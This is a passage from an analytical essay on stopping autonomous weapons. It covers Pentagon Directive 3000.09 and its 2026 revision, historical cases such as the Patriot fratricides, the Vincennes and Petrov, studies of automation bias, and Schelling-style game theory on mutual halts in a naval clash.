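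Concern about misuse may help explain why deployed American intercontinental missiles have no destruct command. Test missiles carry one so that safety officers can destroy a missile that veers off course. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 1990 that governments should add a protected version to deployed nuclear missiles, so that they could destroy one after an unauthorised launch. But an enemy who obtained the codes could destroy a retaliatory strike in flight. This risk is easier to accept for conventional drones, because a navy can survive losing some of them to a forged halt command.

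A supplier may also be able to switch off a weapon's software. In early 2026, the Pentagon took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic after it refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. That June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered agencies to make sure no company or adversary can disable an AI system their missions depend on. Military commanders have good reason to want this, but it also means nobody outside the government could step in if the military's own controls failed.

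### What the Pentagon requires of its weapons

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, contains the most detailed public rules on stopping. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area its commander intends. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further operator input before continuing. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions off, and the design must include appropriate protection against tampering and cyberattack.

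The area limit was new in 2023, as Scharre noted in *Noteworthy* (2023). He concluded that the Pentagon can't field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. But the directive lets commanders decide how large the limits are. Its testing requirement is also softer than the old one, according to Scharre. Tests must now "provide sufficient confidence" in a weapon, whereas before they had to "ensure" its performance.

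A supervised weapon must let its operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This comes close to limiting stopping time and potential damage, but gives no figure for either.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a human in the loop, although War on the Rocks pointed out that officials often cite such a requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that a person can exercise this judgment by deciding where, when and why to launch the weapon, without controlling it manually.

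Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they target equipment rather than people. Since 2023, it has also exempted supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles. Scharre noted that this second exemption isn't limited to local defence against such attacks and doesn't require anyone to be near the weapon to shut it down by hand. In the strait scenario, the ships' air defences and the drones that return fire could therefore arguably skip the senior review if a US operator supervised them. They would still need ordinary testing, including analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior", but the Pentagon can't test them against a rival's actual software.

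The directive does not cover cyber weapons, although cyber operations leave people the least time to intervene. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need. The weapon would still have to follow the basic rule about ending engagements, but the three officials would not have checked that it could. Congress must now be notified of any such waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service.

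### The revision that was due in September

The White House memorandum, dated 5 June 2026, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No new version appears to be public as of early December, so it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued one or what any revision changed.

In late September, Fakti.bg's *US, Russia soften global rules on AI weapons*, a summary of Washington Post reporting, still described the January 2023 text, which is weak evidence that nothing newer had appeared. The Pentagon must tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, but it doesn't have to tell the public, so it could have issued the update quietly. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that it did this with its revised targeting doctrine in April.

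The memorandum gives some idea of what the update should contain. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. That is looser than the 2023 rule. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong ship, reports the result and receives corrected software the next day. Its owners have monitored the outcome and taken corrective action without stopping the attack. The most important thing to check in any new version is whether weapons must still end an engagement or ask an operator when they go beyond their limits.

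Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked Defense Secretary Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of such a quick rewrite. The United States could lose access to bases in allied countries after an accident, and Gallego argued that this gives adversaries a reason to cause one by manipulating hastily fielded weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). An enemy might therefore want to make a weapon fire as well as make it stop, so protecting the halt command alone isn't enough.

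Other critics are more concerned about definitions. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* welcomed the regular reviews but argued that the revision will matter only if it updates the definition of "autonomous weapon system", because people still apply the term mainly to drones and munitions. The House Armed Services Committee wants the directive to cover mission planning too, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This would cover software that recommends targets long before a weapon is in the air, while someone still has time to object.

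### Britain, NATO and nuclear launch

The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, contrasts the American phrase about judgment with the requirement for "appropriate human oversight" in a 2024 British defence ministry publication. The ministry's wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. The word "control" suggests that a person can still intervene after launch, while a commander could exercise judgment once before launch and then leave the weapon alone.

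The difference may be smaller in practice, since both countries let "appropriate" depend on the circumstances. Both belong to NATO, whose principles for military AI call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, and the American directive contains a nearly identical principle. The directive is more specific about ending an engagement than the British phrases are. None of this wording sets a maximum stopping time, so it is harder to test than the mine rules.

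Policies on nuclear weapons are firmer. In 2022, Britain, France and the United States pledged to keep human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions to use nuclear weapons. Russia and China did not join the pledge. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, and under a law from December 2024, it is American policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the order requires positive human actions.

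These commitments are easier to make because nuclear forces normally do nothing until an authenticated order arrives, so if communications fail, usually nobody launches. By contrast, a ship's air defence on automatic keeps firing until somebody stops it. Even a rushed nuclear decision allows minutes, so a person can approve the launch without making the weapon useless. The nuclear policies are therefore a good model for large strikes on new targets, but a poor one for shooting down missiles.

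Nuclear planners also face the lost-link problem, because an attack could kill the people who are supposed to give the order. Each British prime minister writes letters telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if the government has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, often known as the "Dead Hand". According to the journalist David Hoffman, Soviet leaders could switch it on in a crisis. If it then detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, authority to launch would pass to a few officers in a deep bunker. Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version but decided to leave the last step to those officers.

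## Whether a human operator can stop the system in time

Soviet planners left Perimeter's last step to a few officers, presumably hoping they would recognise a mistake the machine had missed. Most stop controls also rely on a person to catch such mistakes. How well that works depends on what else the person is doing, what they can see and how many seconds they have.

### Three roles for one person

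Scharre divided the work of a weapon's operator into three roles. An essential operator does something the weapon can't do for itself, such as steering. A moral agent judges whether an attack is worth the harm it may do to bystanders. A fail-safe steps in when the weapon goes wrong or the situation changes.

One American officer filled all three roles on 17 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo. Two F-15Es had orders to attack a mobile radar in Serbia. One of them launched an AGM-130, a weapon with an infrared camera in its nose. The officer steered it by remote control from the aircraft. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer said, "I'm ditching in this field," and steered the weapon into open ground several hundred metres away. The recording later showed a Serbian Orthodox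 church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

Nine seconds were enough because the officer had almost every advantage. The officer was already watching the right picture, was steering the weapon by hand, had only one weapon to think about and could safely discard it.

Automation usually takes over the steering first. Scharre pointed out that a crew dropping a satellite-guided bomb could still act as moral agent and fail-safe if it could see the target and the bomb accepted an order to abort. But steering also kept the operator's attention on the target. People who serve only as a fail-safe have nothing to do on most days, yet must notice the one moment when they are needed.

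### The two Patriot shootdowns

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces part of the problem to the weapon's origins. Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, learned from one of its engineers that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates in lower airspace, where missiles and aircraft are much easier to confuse, and Hawley's early studies advised against using automatic mode on aircraft. The Army then used the mode against Iraqi ballistic missiles in the 1991 Gulf War and, in Hawley's view, trusted it far too much afterward.

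The first loss was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. Scharre dates it to 24 March, but the British accident summary, quoted in The Register (2004), puts the aircraft on its return flight at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like Patriot's own. The battery then sent the coded signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply.

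The Patriot system was in its semi-autonomous mode, so the crew had to decide whether to fire. They had about a minute, and they chose to fire. An Army investigation later criticised Patriot units for "trusting the system without question".

The identification failure was foreseeable. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the identification system had performed badly in many exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

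After this loss, commanders put the launchers on standby. The batteries could stay in automatic mode but couldn't fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley thought the commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

The precaution backfired on 2 April, when a false missile track led to the loss of the US Navy F/A-18C. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were still set to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired.

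Patriot's operators had one more chance to stop the missile, because they can abort it in flight. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who hadn't aborted it. Hawley thought this was unfair because the evidence looked clear only in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

### Why people stopped the series and not the first shot

Two of Patriot's 11 engagements in the invasion hit friendly aircraft. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory called that 18 percent rate unacceptable. The other nine were against Iraqi missiles, and all nine probably succeeded. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down only about one friendly aircraft per 20,000 sorties.

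The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Even if the software had mistaken only one friendly flight in 4,500 for a missile, about half of its missile alerts would have been false. The Defense Science Board found that crews had trained to trust the software. That trust makes sense under heavy missile attack, when most alerts are real, but it was misplaced over Iraq in 2003.

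The Patriot crew's approval did little to protect the Tornado because nearly all the crew's information came from the same software that had mislabelled the aircraft. Patriot was poorly connected to other radars and control centres, and the Board wrote that a battery could be "very much alone".

After the shootdown, people knew that a friendly aircraft was missing, information the software lacked. They also had hours or days to respond. Scharre argued that a Patriot without human control could have gone on killing friendly crews, because the conditions that led to the Tornado's loss were likely to recur. A day after that loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired on the radar and destroyed it. Nobody died, but the underlying problem remained.

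Scharre compared a person in the loop to a financial circuit breaker, because having to approve each shot creates a pause before the next. In Iraq, that pause gave commanders time to change the rules. In the strait scenario, the next round of fire comes perhaps ten seconds later, long before anyone could learn what the first shot had hit. People could prevent a series of shots there only if the system had to wait for their approval.

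### Petrov's doubt and the Vincennes

Soviet satellites raised the false alarm about five American missiles just after midnight on 26 September 1983. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people, and the Soviet Union was on alert for retaliation. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to headquarters.

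Petrov knew that the warning system was new and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. A first strike with only five missiles also made no sense to him, since it would have left the Soviet Union able to destroy the United States in return. After about five minutes, he reported a malfunction, though he later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' false alarm.

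On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. The ship's Aegis system recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian code. But a crew member had reported a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and others called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship. The airliner did not answer the ship's radio warnings, many of which went out on a military frequency it couldn't receive. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

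Petrov doubted a machine that was wrong, but in the *Vincennes* case Aegis had the right data. The ship's large displays didn't show altitude, so the crew had to read it off smaller screens in the middle of a gunfight. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) therefore simplifies a little when it says that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected this. Ding (2024) examined both the *Vincennes* and the Patriot cases and considered software development choices central to them, without denying that people also made mistakes.

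The difference in time was fairly small, so it probably doesn't explain why one man waited and the other fired. Their expectations matter more. Petrov had a clear idea of what a real attack would look like, and five missiles didn't fit it. The crew of the *Vincennes* expected an attack from the air. Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on the frigate *Stark* the year before, and the Navy had blamed the *Stark*'s captain for failing to defend the ship.

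Waiting was also less risky for Petrov than for Rogers. If Petrov had been wrong, Soviet radars would have picked up the missiles several minutes later, and other people would still have had some time to respond. Rogers's ship might have been hit within a minute or two. The captain of the *Sides*, an American frigate that was watching the same aircraft but wasn't in a gunfight, judged that it was no threat.

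An officer in the strait would be in Rogers's position, with even less time. The officer would be more likely to decide correctly with a display that made the climb obvious, or with a defence that could safely wait until the aircraft was closer.

### What the experiments found

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it. Algorithm aversion is the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's good advice. Researchers have recently tested soldiers and trainee officers for both, and the results are more reassuring than the Patriot cases.

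Kahn and colleagues tested US Army cadets at West Point in 2025 and compared them with civilians of similar age and education. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested Australian trainee officers in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?* In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) described a study, conducted with two other researchers, that used a replica of a real targeting system. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the sample was 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) tested only civilians in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, but their result is the most worrying.

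| Study | Participants | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 cadets, 702 civilians | Tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones within 7 or 10 seconds, then reconsider after advice | Cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice in 3.9% of trials, civilians in 9.0% |
| Shereshevsky | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Approve or reject strikes | Less willing to approve on AI intelligence than on human intelligence |
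| Dobos and colleagues | 81 Australian trainee officers | Decide whether to shoot a person in a video | AI labels, right or wrong, made no significant difference |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 and 423 civilians | Remember whether a briefly shown place held enemies or civilians | Reversed their answer in 58% and 67% of cases when a robot disagreed at random |

The cadets' 3.9 percent understates the problem because about half of those trials were ones in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. When its advice was wrong, the rate was about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, according to the paper's statistical model. The cadets also did much better in practice rounds, though the model adjusts for this. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told that the adviser had been extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human analyst. That is sensible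 as long as the claim about testing is true.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials suggests that it includes every easy round with AI advice, even those in which a cadet already had the right answer and so had no reason to change it.

In the Israeli study, participants were most reluctant to rely on AI when a strike threatened many civilians. This reluctance disappeared when they got more detailed information. Shereshevsky found no automation bias but called for caution because this was a single study.

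The Australian trainees seem to have relied on what they saw rather than on the labels, partly because the researchers had told them that the labels could be wrong. The published estimates imply that, in the sharper version of one scene, trainees decided correctly about 93 percent of the time when a stranger carried a rifle but only about 29 percent of the time when the stranger carried a camera. Most of them shot in the camera case, and correct labels did not noticeably help.

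The civilians in Holbrook and colleagues' experiments had little information besides the robot's opinion. They saw each image for 0.65 seconds, were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers, and never learned whether they or the robot had been right. When the robot disagreed, their accuracy fell by 18 percentage points in the first experiment and 24 in the second. People who kept their first answers had been more confident in them initially.

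The studies suggest that people defer to a machine mainly when they can't check its answer. Military training may also make people less likely to defer, but the cadets and trainees had ways to check: the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, and the trainees could watch the video. The Patriot crew had to judge a symbol on a screen, as would an officer in the strait, so in that respect both are more like the civilians than the cadets.

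None of these experiments asked anyone to stop a weapon that was already firing. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no alert. For a person on the loop, these may be the most important errors, since doing nothing lets the weapon continue.

### How many weapons one person can watch

Researchers who study robots use a simple estimate, called fan-out, of how many machines one person can control:

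fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a machine can safely run without attention, and interaction time is how long a person needs for each check or command. If a drone can fly alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can handle six such drones. If a drone in a clash must not misbehave for more than 10 seconds and each check takes 5 seconds, one person can handle only three.

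In tests, one person can supervise more machines when the machines are reliable and the person mainly gives them tasks. In a simulation by Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain, published in 2007, people could redirect 12 Tomahawk missiles in flight but did markedly worse with 16. In a US military exercise in 2021, one person directed a swarm of more than 100 drones and ground vehicles by choosing from prepared group manoeuvres rather than steering individual vehicles. Julie Adams and colleagues at Oregon State University estimated that this commander was overloaded only about 3 percent of the time.

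But directing 100 drones is much easier than noticing which one has gone wrong. At five seconds per drone, checking them all takes more than eight minutes. A drone that failed at a random moment would go unchecked for about four minutes on average, twice as long as the clash in the strait. The supervisor therefore needs software to point out the suspicious drone, which again raises the question of whether to trust it. In the experiment in *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, 32 people similarly guided many aircraft while an AI agent recommended routes.

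Long quiet periods make supervision harder still. After the Patriot accidents, the general in charge of the Army's air defence centre asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Reliable machines can make this worse. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. The supervisor of a weapon that errs once in ten years may therefore have stopped expecting errors.

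### When there is less time to think

Time pressure weakens oversight even while an operator still has time to physically respond. Operators first lose the time to ask for more information, then to consider another explanation, and finally to do anything except accept or refuse a recommendation. CIGI's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* warns that judgment becomes procedural when recommendations arrive faster than people can question them.

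A high volume of targets also leaves less time to review each one. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts might find 100 targets in a year while an AI system finds 50 in a day. A single reviewer working eight hours would then have less than ten minutes for each.

Scharre gives an example from chess. In the years after a computer beat the world champion, teams of people and programs could play better than either alone, but in games with only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the human partner added nothing and could do harm. The comparison is too pessimistic in one respect, because a chess program never faces a situation outside the rules. A human fail-safe is meant for surprises, such as sunlight on clouds, and may be useful even if the machine is better at everything routine.

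At least one fast weapon also keeps a person in the loop. C-RAM, which protects American bases from rockets and mortar shells, tracks and aims automatically and marks off the airspace around friendly aircraft so that it won't fire there. An operator still confirms each target before the weapon fires. This works because the operator has to answer only one narrow question. It is less clear how often an operator with seconds to decide would refuse.

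### What would help an operator

Training is the most obvious remedy, but it has to cover the mistakes that operators need to catch. According to the British accident summary, the Patriot crew's training had not focused on identifying false alarms. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) reports that, according to an Army briefing, Patriot officers had spent 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to track everything else in the air. More training of the same kind might have made them approve mistaken shots faster.

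A navy should therefore include convincing false tracks in its drills, without telling crews which drills contain them. Airport security similarly inserts fake images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. The navy could then measure how often its crews stop a mistaken attack and how long they take, instead of assuming a stopping time. The drills would also have to include tracks that represent real threats, or crews would learn to stop every attack.

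Displays could show operators why an alarm might be false. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) proposes tools that deliberately add friction, including "defeaters", which give operators reasons to doubt a recommendation. In the *Vincennes* case, a useful defeater would have been a large message that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code. In the Tornado case, it could have been a reminder that friendly aircraft often failed to answer the identification signal.

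Such a display needs some evidence that doesn't depend on the original classification, or it will only repeat the mistake. When a missile is 30 seconds away, an operator may have a second or two to read the display, but not enough time to read a list of arguments. Explanations that only make software more persuasive could do harm. In the Israeli study, more information made people more willing to accept the AI's recommendations, which helps only when the recommendations are good.

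Much of this has to happen before a military buys the weapon. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and recommends certification before the government awards a contract. The Patriot case partly contradicts this, since the Army could still change the settings, training and procedures after the accidents. But it couldn't quickly fix the identification system or connect every battery to better information.

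Finally, operators need to know that they can halt a weapon without ruining their careers. Earlier cases are mixed. The captain of the *Stark* left the Navy after failing to shoot, while Rogers kept command of the *Vincennes* and later received a medal for that tour. Petrov received a reprimand for not filling in his logbook during the false alarm, and the Patriot officer faced one for letting a missile fly on.

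Many airlines promise not to punish pilots who abandon a landing, even if it turns out that they could have landed safely. A military could make the same promise to anyone who halts a weapon in good faith. The promise would be easier to keep if the halt left defensive fire on. Abandoning a landing takes a few minutes and some fuel, but an officer who switches off a ship's defences by mistake may be killed as a result.

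## Why stopping first is risky

A captain in the strait who halts the ship's fire is betting that the other navy will halt too. If it does, both crews probably live and the two governments can argue about the drone later. If it doesn't, the ship is under attack and not firing back. Velez-Green, writing in Defense One, described the same problem for the operators of two networks that are hacking back at each other. He called it a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both stopped.

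### The game with and without defences

Suppose each navy scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 4. The table shows illustrative scores for one navy, and the other navy's table is the same.

| | The other navy halts | The other navy continues |
|---|---|---|
| This navy halts | 3 | 0 |
| This navy continues | 4 | 1 |

If the other navy halts, continuing earns 4 instead of 3, because the captain can sink a ship that has stopped firing. If the other navy continues, continuing earns 1 instead of 0. So continuing always pays, and two captains who reason this way get 1 each when they could have had 3. Talking doesn't help, because a captain who fully believes the other's promise to halt still does better by continuing. (A captain who only wants the fight to end might prefer a mutual halt to sinking the other ship, but the other captain can't count on that.)

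Suppose a halt stops only attacks on new targets and leaves both navies free to shoot down incoming weapons. A navy that breaks such a pause does much less damage, so its payoff might fall from 4 to 2. Continuing is still better against a navy that continues, but halting is now better against one that halts. If *p* is the chance that the other navy halts, halting has an average payoff of 3*p* and continuing has one of 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Halting is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 50 percent. If the defences also save part of a force that halts alone, raising its payoff from 0 to 0.5, the threshold falls to one third.

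Protecting the side that halts isn't enough by itself. If halting alone earned 0.5 but exploiting a halt still earned 4, continuing would still be the better choice whatever the other side did. A captain will give up on exploiting a halt only if the enemy's ship is hard to hit, so each navy has a reason to hope the other's air defences work.

The real payoffs depend on facts that a navy can partly estimate. The gain from cheating depends mostly on how many missiles the cheater could launch before anyone noticed, and how many would get through. A ship is a tempting target if it is almost out of interceptors or needs five minutes to resume firing. The payoffs also depend on how destructive continued fighting would be. If continuing were worth only 0.25 to each side instead of 1, the 50 percent threshold would fall to 20 percent.

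Unreliable stop controls make stopping first riskier. If a captain thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the other navy wants to halt, and that navy's controls work 81 percent of the time, as in the earlier four-step example, the chance that it halts is about 49 percent. That is just below the 50 percent threshold but well above the threshold of one third.

Captains and governments may also value the outcomes differently. A government might accept a one-in-five chance of losing a ship to avoid a war, while few captains would accept those odds for their own crew. This is a good reason for governments to decide before a crisis when their ships should pause.

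### The burglar downstairs

Thomas Schelling, an economist who became a leading nuclear strategist of the Cold War, used the version of the game with a 50 percent threshold in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), with the same payoffs on a different scale. The paper later became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980 edition).

Schelling began with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would rather the burglar left. But each may shoot because the other might shoot, or might expect to be shot: "so he thinks we shall; so he will; so we must."

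In Schelling's first mathematical model, such fears did not feed on each other, though he had set out to show that they do. Each side had a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, by mistake or irrationally, and both sides calculated whether to attack. When that chance was 20 percent on each side, neither had a reason to attack, but when it was 80 percent on even one side, both attacked. The tipping point was 50 percent. Below it, each side could work out that the other had no good reason to attack, so worrying about the other's worries gave it no further reason to attack.

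When Schelling replaced calculation with nervousness, the fears did build up, because each person's visible fright made the other more likely to shoot. An imperfect warning system has the same effect even if everybody stays calm. A defender can adjust it to miss fewer attacking aircraft, but it will then mistake more seagulls for aircraft. When an attack seems more likely, a sensible defender accepts more false alarms. That makes the defender more dangerous to the other side, which then has a reason to do the same.

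Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each navy starts with a 2 percent chance of firing by mistake and adds half a percentage point for every point of risk it sees in the other. Both end up at 4 percent. If each adds nine tenths of a point instead, both end up at 20 percent. If each adds a full point, the risk keeps climbing until one of them fires.

This version fits the strait better than the reassuring one, which requires both sides to know how likely the other is to attack by mistake. Two navies with secret software don't know that, but they can tell when a crisis is getting worse, and each can respond by lowering the threshold at which its ships' computers treat a radar track as a missile.

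Schelling concluded from his model that a country can sometimes make itself safer by visibly weakening its ability to attack by surprise. In one of his examples, one side has a 60 percent chance of attacking when it shouldn't, and its steadier opponent has a 20 percent chance. The steadier side attacks in self-defence, the other side expects this and attacks too, and both lose. If the steadier side could not achieve surprise, it would gain nothing by attacking, and both would do better by holding fire.

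Schelling compared the two sides to distrustful business partners who each keep a padlock on a shared vault, and said that if one can't afford a padlock, the other should pay for it. A navy could apply this by keeping its armed drones far enough away that the other fleet would have time to see them coming. In *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a 1960 essay reprinted in *Dædalus* in 2005, Schelling considered measures against surprise attack compatible with a national military policy, rather than the concession officers might see in them, because cooperating with an enemy can improve one's own military position.

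### Pauses that a rival can recognise

Two captains who both want to stop still have to settle on the same kind of stop, probably without discussing it. Schelling called this tacit bargaining and thought people could be good at it if the situation offered one conspicuous answer, a focal point. He asked an informal sample of people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two couldn't communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everyone chose noon.

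In a more military puzzle, two commanders each drew a line on a map to divide a territory, and their troops would clash unless the lines matched. Roughly two thirds of the people on each side drew the line along the river. Among those who drew it elsewhere, only one of 56 possible pairings matched.

The river also gives a retreating army somewhere to stop. Schelling argued that both sides will expect the troops to make a stand there, but that once they retreat even slightly past it, nobody knows where they will stop. Similarly, a negotiator who lowers a demand from 60 percent to 50 can hold firm there, while one who drops to 49 seems likely to keep conceding.

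A pause in the strait therefore has to be simple enough for the other navy to recognise under fire. Not firing on ships with people aboard is a clear limit, and so is keeping every weapon on one's own side of the strait. Cutting the rate of fire by 40 percent would probably look like a shortage of missiles. The other navy has little reason to believe a radio message, so the pause should also be visible on its own radar, for instance as drones turning around and flying home.

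Keeping the pause short limits what a navy can lose by trying it. With the original payoffs, under which continuing was always the better choice, the fight can be divided into ten equal periods, with a tenth of each payoff at stake in each. A navy pauses in the first period and then copies what the other navy did in the previous period. If the other never pauses, the first navy earns 0.1 less than it would by fighting throughout. If both follow this plan, they pause throughout and earn 3 each, whereas a navy that fought throughout against the plan would earn only 1.3. The plan is worth trying if there is more than about a 6 percent chance that the other navy is following it too.

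That figure is too optimistic for a real fight. It assumes that damage is spread evenly across the periods, although one salvo can sink a ship. A rival that knows which period is the last can also cheat in it. Each navy also has to notice within one period whether the other has paused. In a two-minute clash a period lasts 12 seconds, so software would have to detect the pause. Short trial pauses look much more practical in a missile exchange that lasts for hours.

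Software may be easier to stop than a frightened captain. A system that only returns fire will stop when the other side does, even if nobody programmed it for a truce, so the exchange ends once the last missiles have landed. But the drones in the strait attacked the destroyer on their own initiative after losing one drone, and a system like that doesn't stop just because its target has. People can also see a halted enemy as an opportunity, or provoke the halt on purpose.

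### The pressure to decide faster

Military planners have worried much more about being slow than about being unable to stop. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary who did much to bring AI into the American military, had asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make bad but faster decisions.

According to *Stopping 'Killer Robots'* (Sauer, 2016), Work said in March 2016 that the United States would not let machines make lethal decisions, except where events move faster than human reactions, as in cyber and electronic warfare. But he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate those decisions to machines, and that the Pentagon hadn't "fully figured out" how to compete with such a rival. Later that year Frank Kendall, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, told Breaking Defense (2016) that he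 expected some adversaries to be less careful about killing innocent civilians and therefore to decide more quickly.

By December 2023 the tone was less tentative. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success* reports that one Air Force leader told a defence forum that people can watch over an AI system, "but if you try to intervene you are going to lose." Taken literally, that rules out a human circuit breaker.

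American doctrine is moving in the same direction. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new principles for joint targeting, the procedures by which its forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg reviewed the unpublished text, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes an expected shift from today's systems, in which a human initiates actions, to systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future warfare and the progress of America's adversaries may require completely autonomous systems. In a memo a month earlier, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg had called for faster AI-enabled decisions to link sensors with weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

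The doctrine also calls for caution about relying on AI output without human oversight, and it leaves commanders responsible for what their forces attack. It describes the moral and legal problems of relying on AI alone as serious and in need of clear ethical guidelines, but it doesn't provide those guidelines.

The Pentagon replied to Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This description of current practice is consistent with the doctrine, because the new chapter is about the future. The reply also leaves the Pentagon to decide which decisions are critical.

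In the halt-or-continue game, having AI initiate attacks while people monitor matters because it changes what happens when a person does nothing. If people initiate attacks, an officer who is confused or can't reach headquarters halts them by waiting. If AI initiates them, they continue while the officer waits, and halting them takes a deliberate act by somebody who may have to justify it afterwards.

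Some members of Congress want to slow this down. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the Senate's defence bill that would write the Pentagon's existing directive on autonomous weapons into law (Small Wars Journal, 2026). The directive doesn't require a human in the loop, so the law wouldn't either. But a legal limit would be harder for the Pentagon to drop quickly, so a rival might find it more believable.

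### Whether speed deters

There is a serious case for going faster. Horowitz and colleagues, who are wary of flash wars, accept that machines' quicker reactions would give an automated force an edge. An autonomous aircraft might spot and avoid air defences sooner, for example, and many such small advantages would speed up a whole campaign. Acting first can also matter a great deal. Scharre said the United States expects China to open a war over Taiwan with huge missile salvos against American air bases. If the missiles crater the runways before the aircraft take off, pilots waiting for a careful decision will be stuck on the ground.

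Fast forces may also prevent the attack. Scharre suggested that countries may be less willing to consider a first strike if they know the other side can now respond more quickly and reliably. The same reasoning can support a pause, because a navy that can resume firing within seconds gives its rival less to gain by cheating, as the modified game requires.

The risk of stopping first depends on which capabilities militaries make faster. Faster interceptors reduce the gain from attacking a force that has paused, while faster strikes on runways and launchers increase it and make the other side's officers afraid to wait. Horowitz and colleagues point out that reacting faster might deter an enemy and buy time if only one side does it, but could harm both sides if both do. They cite Schelling's "premium on haste". They also warn that a nuclear-armed country that fears losing a conventional war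 within hours might escalate to nuclear weapons while it still can.

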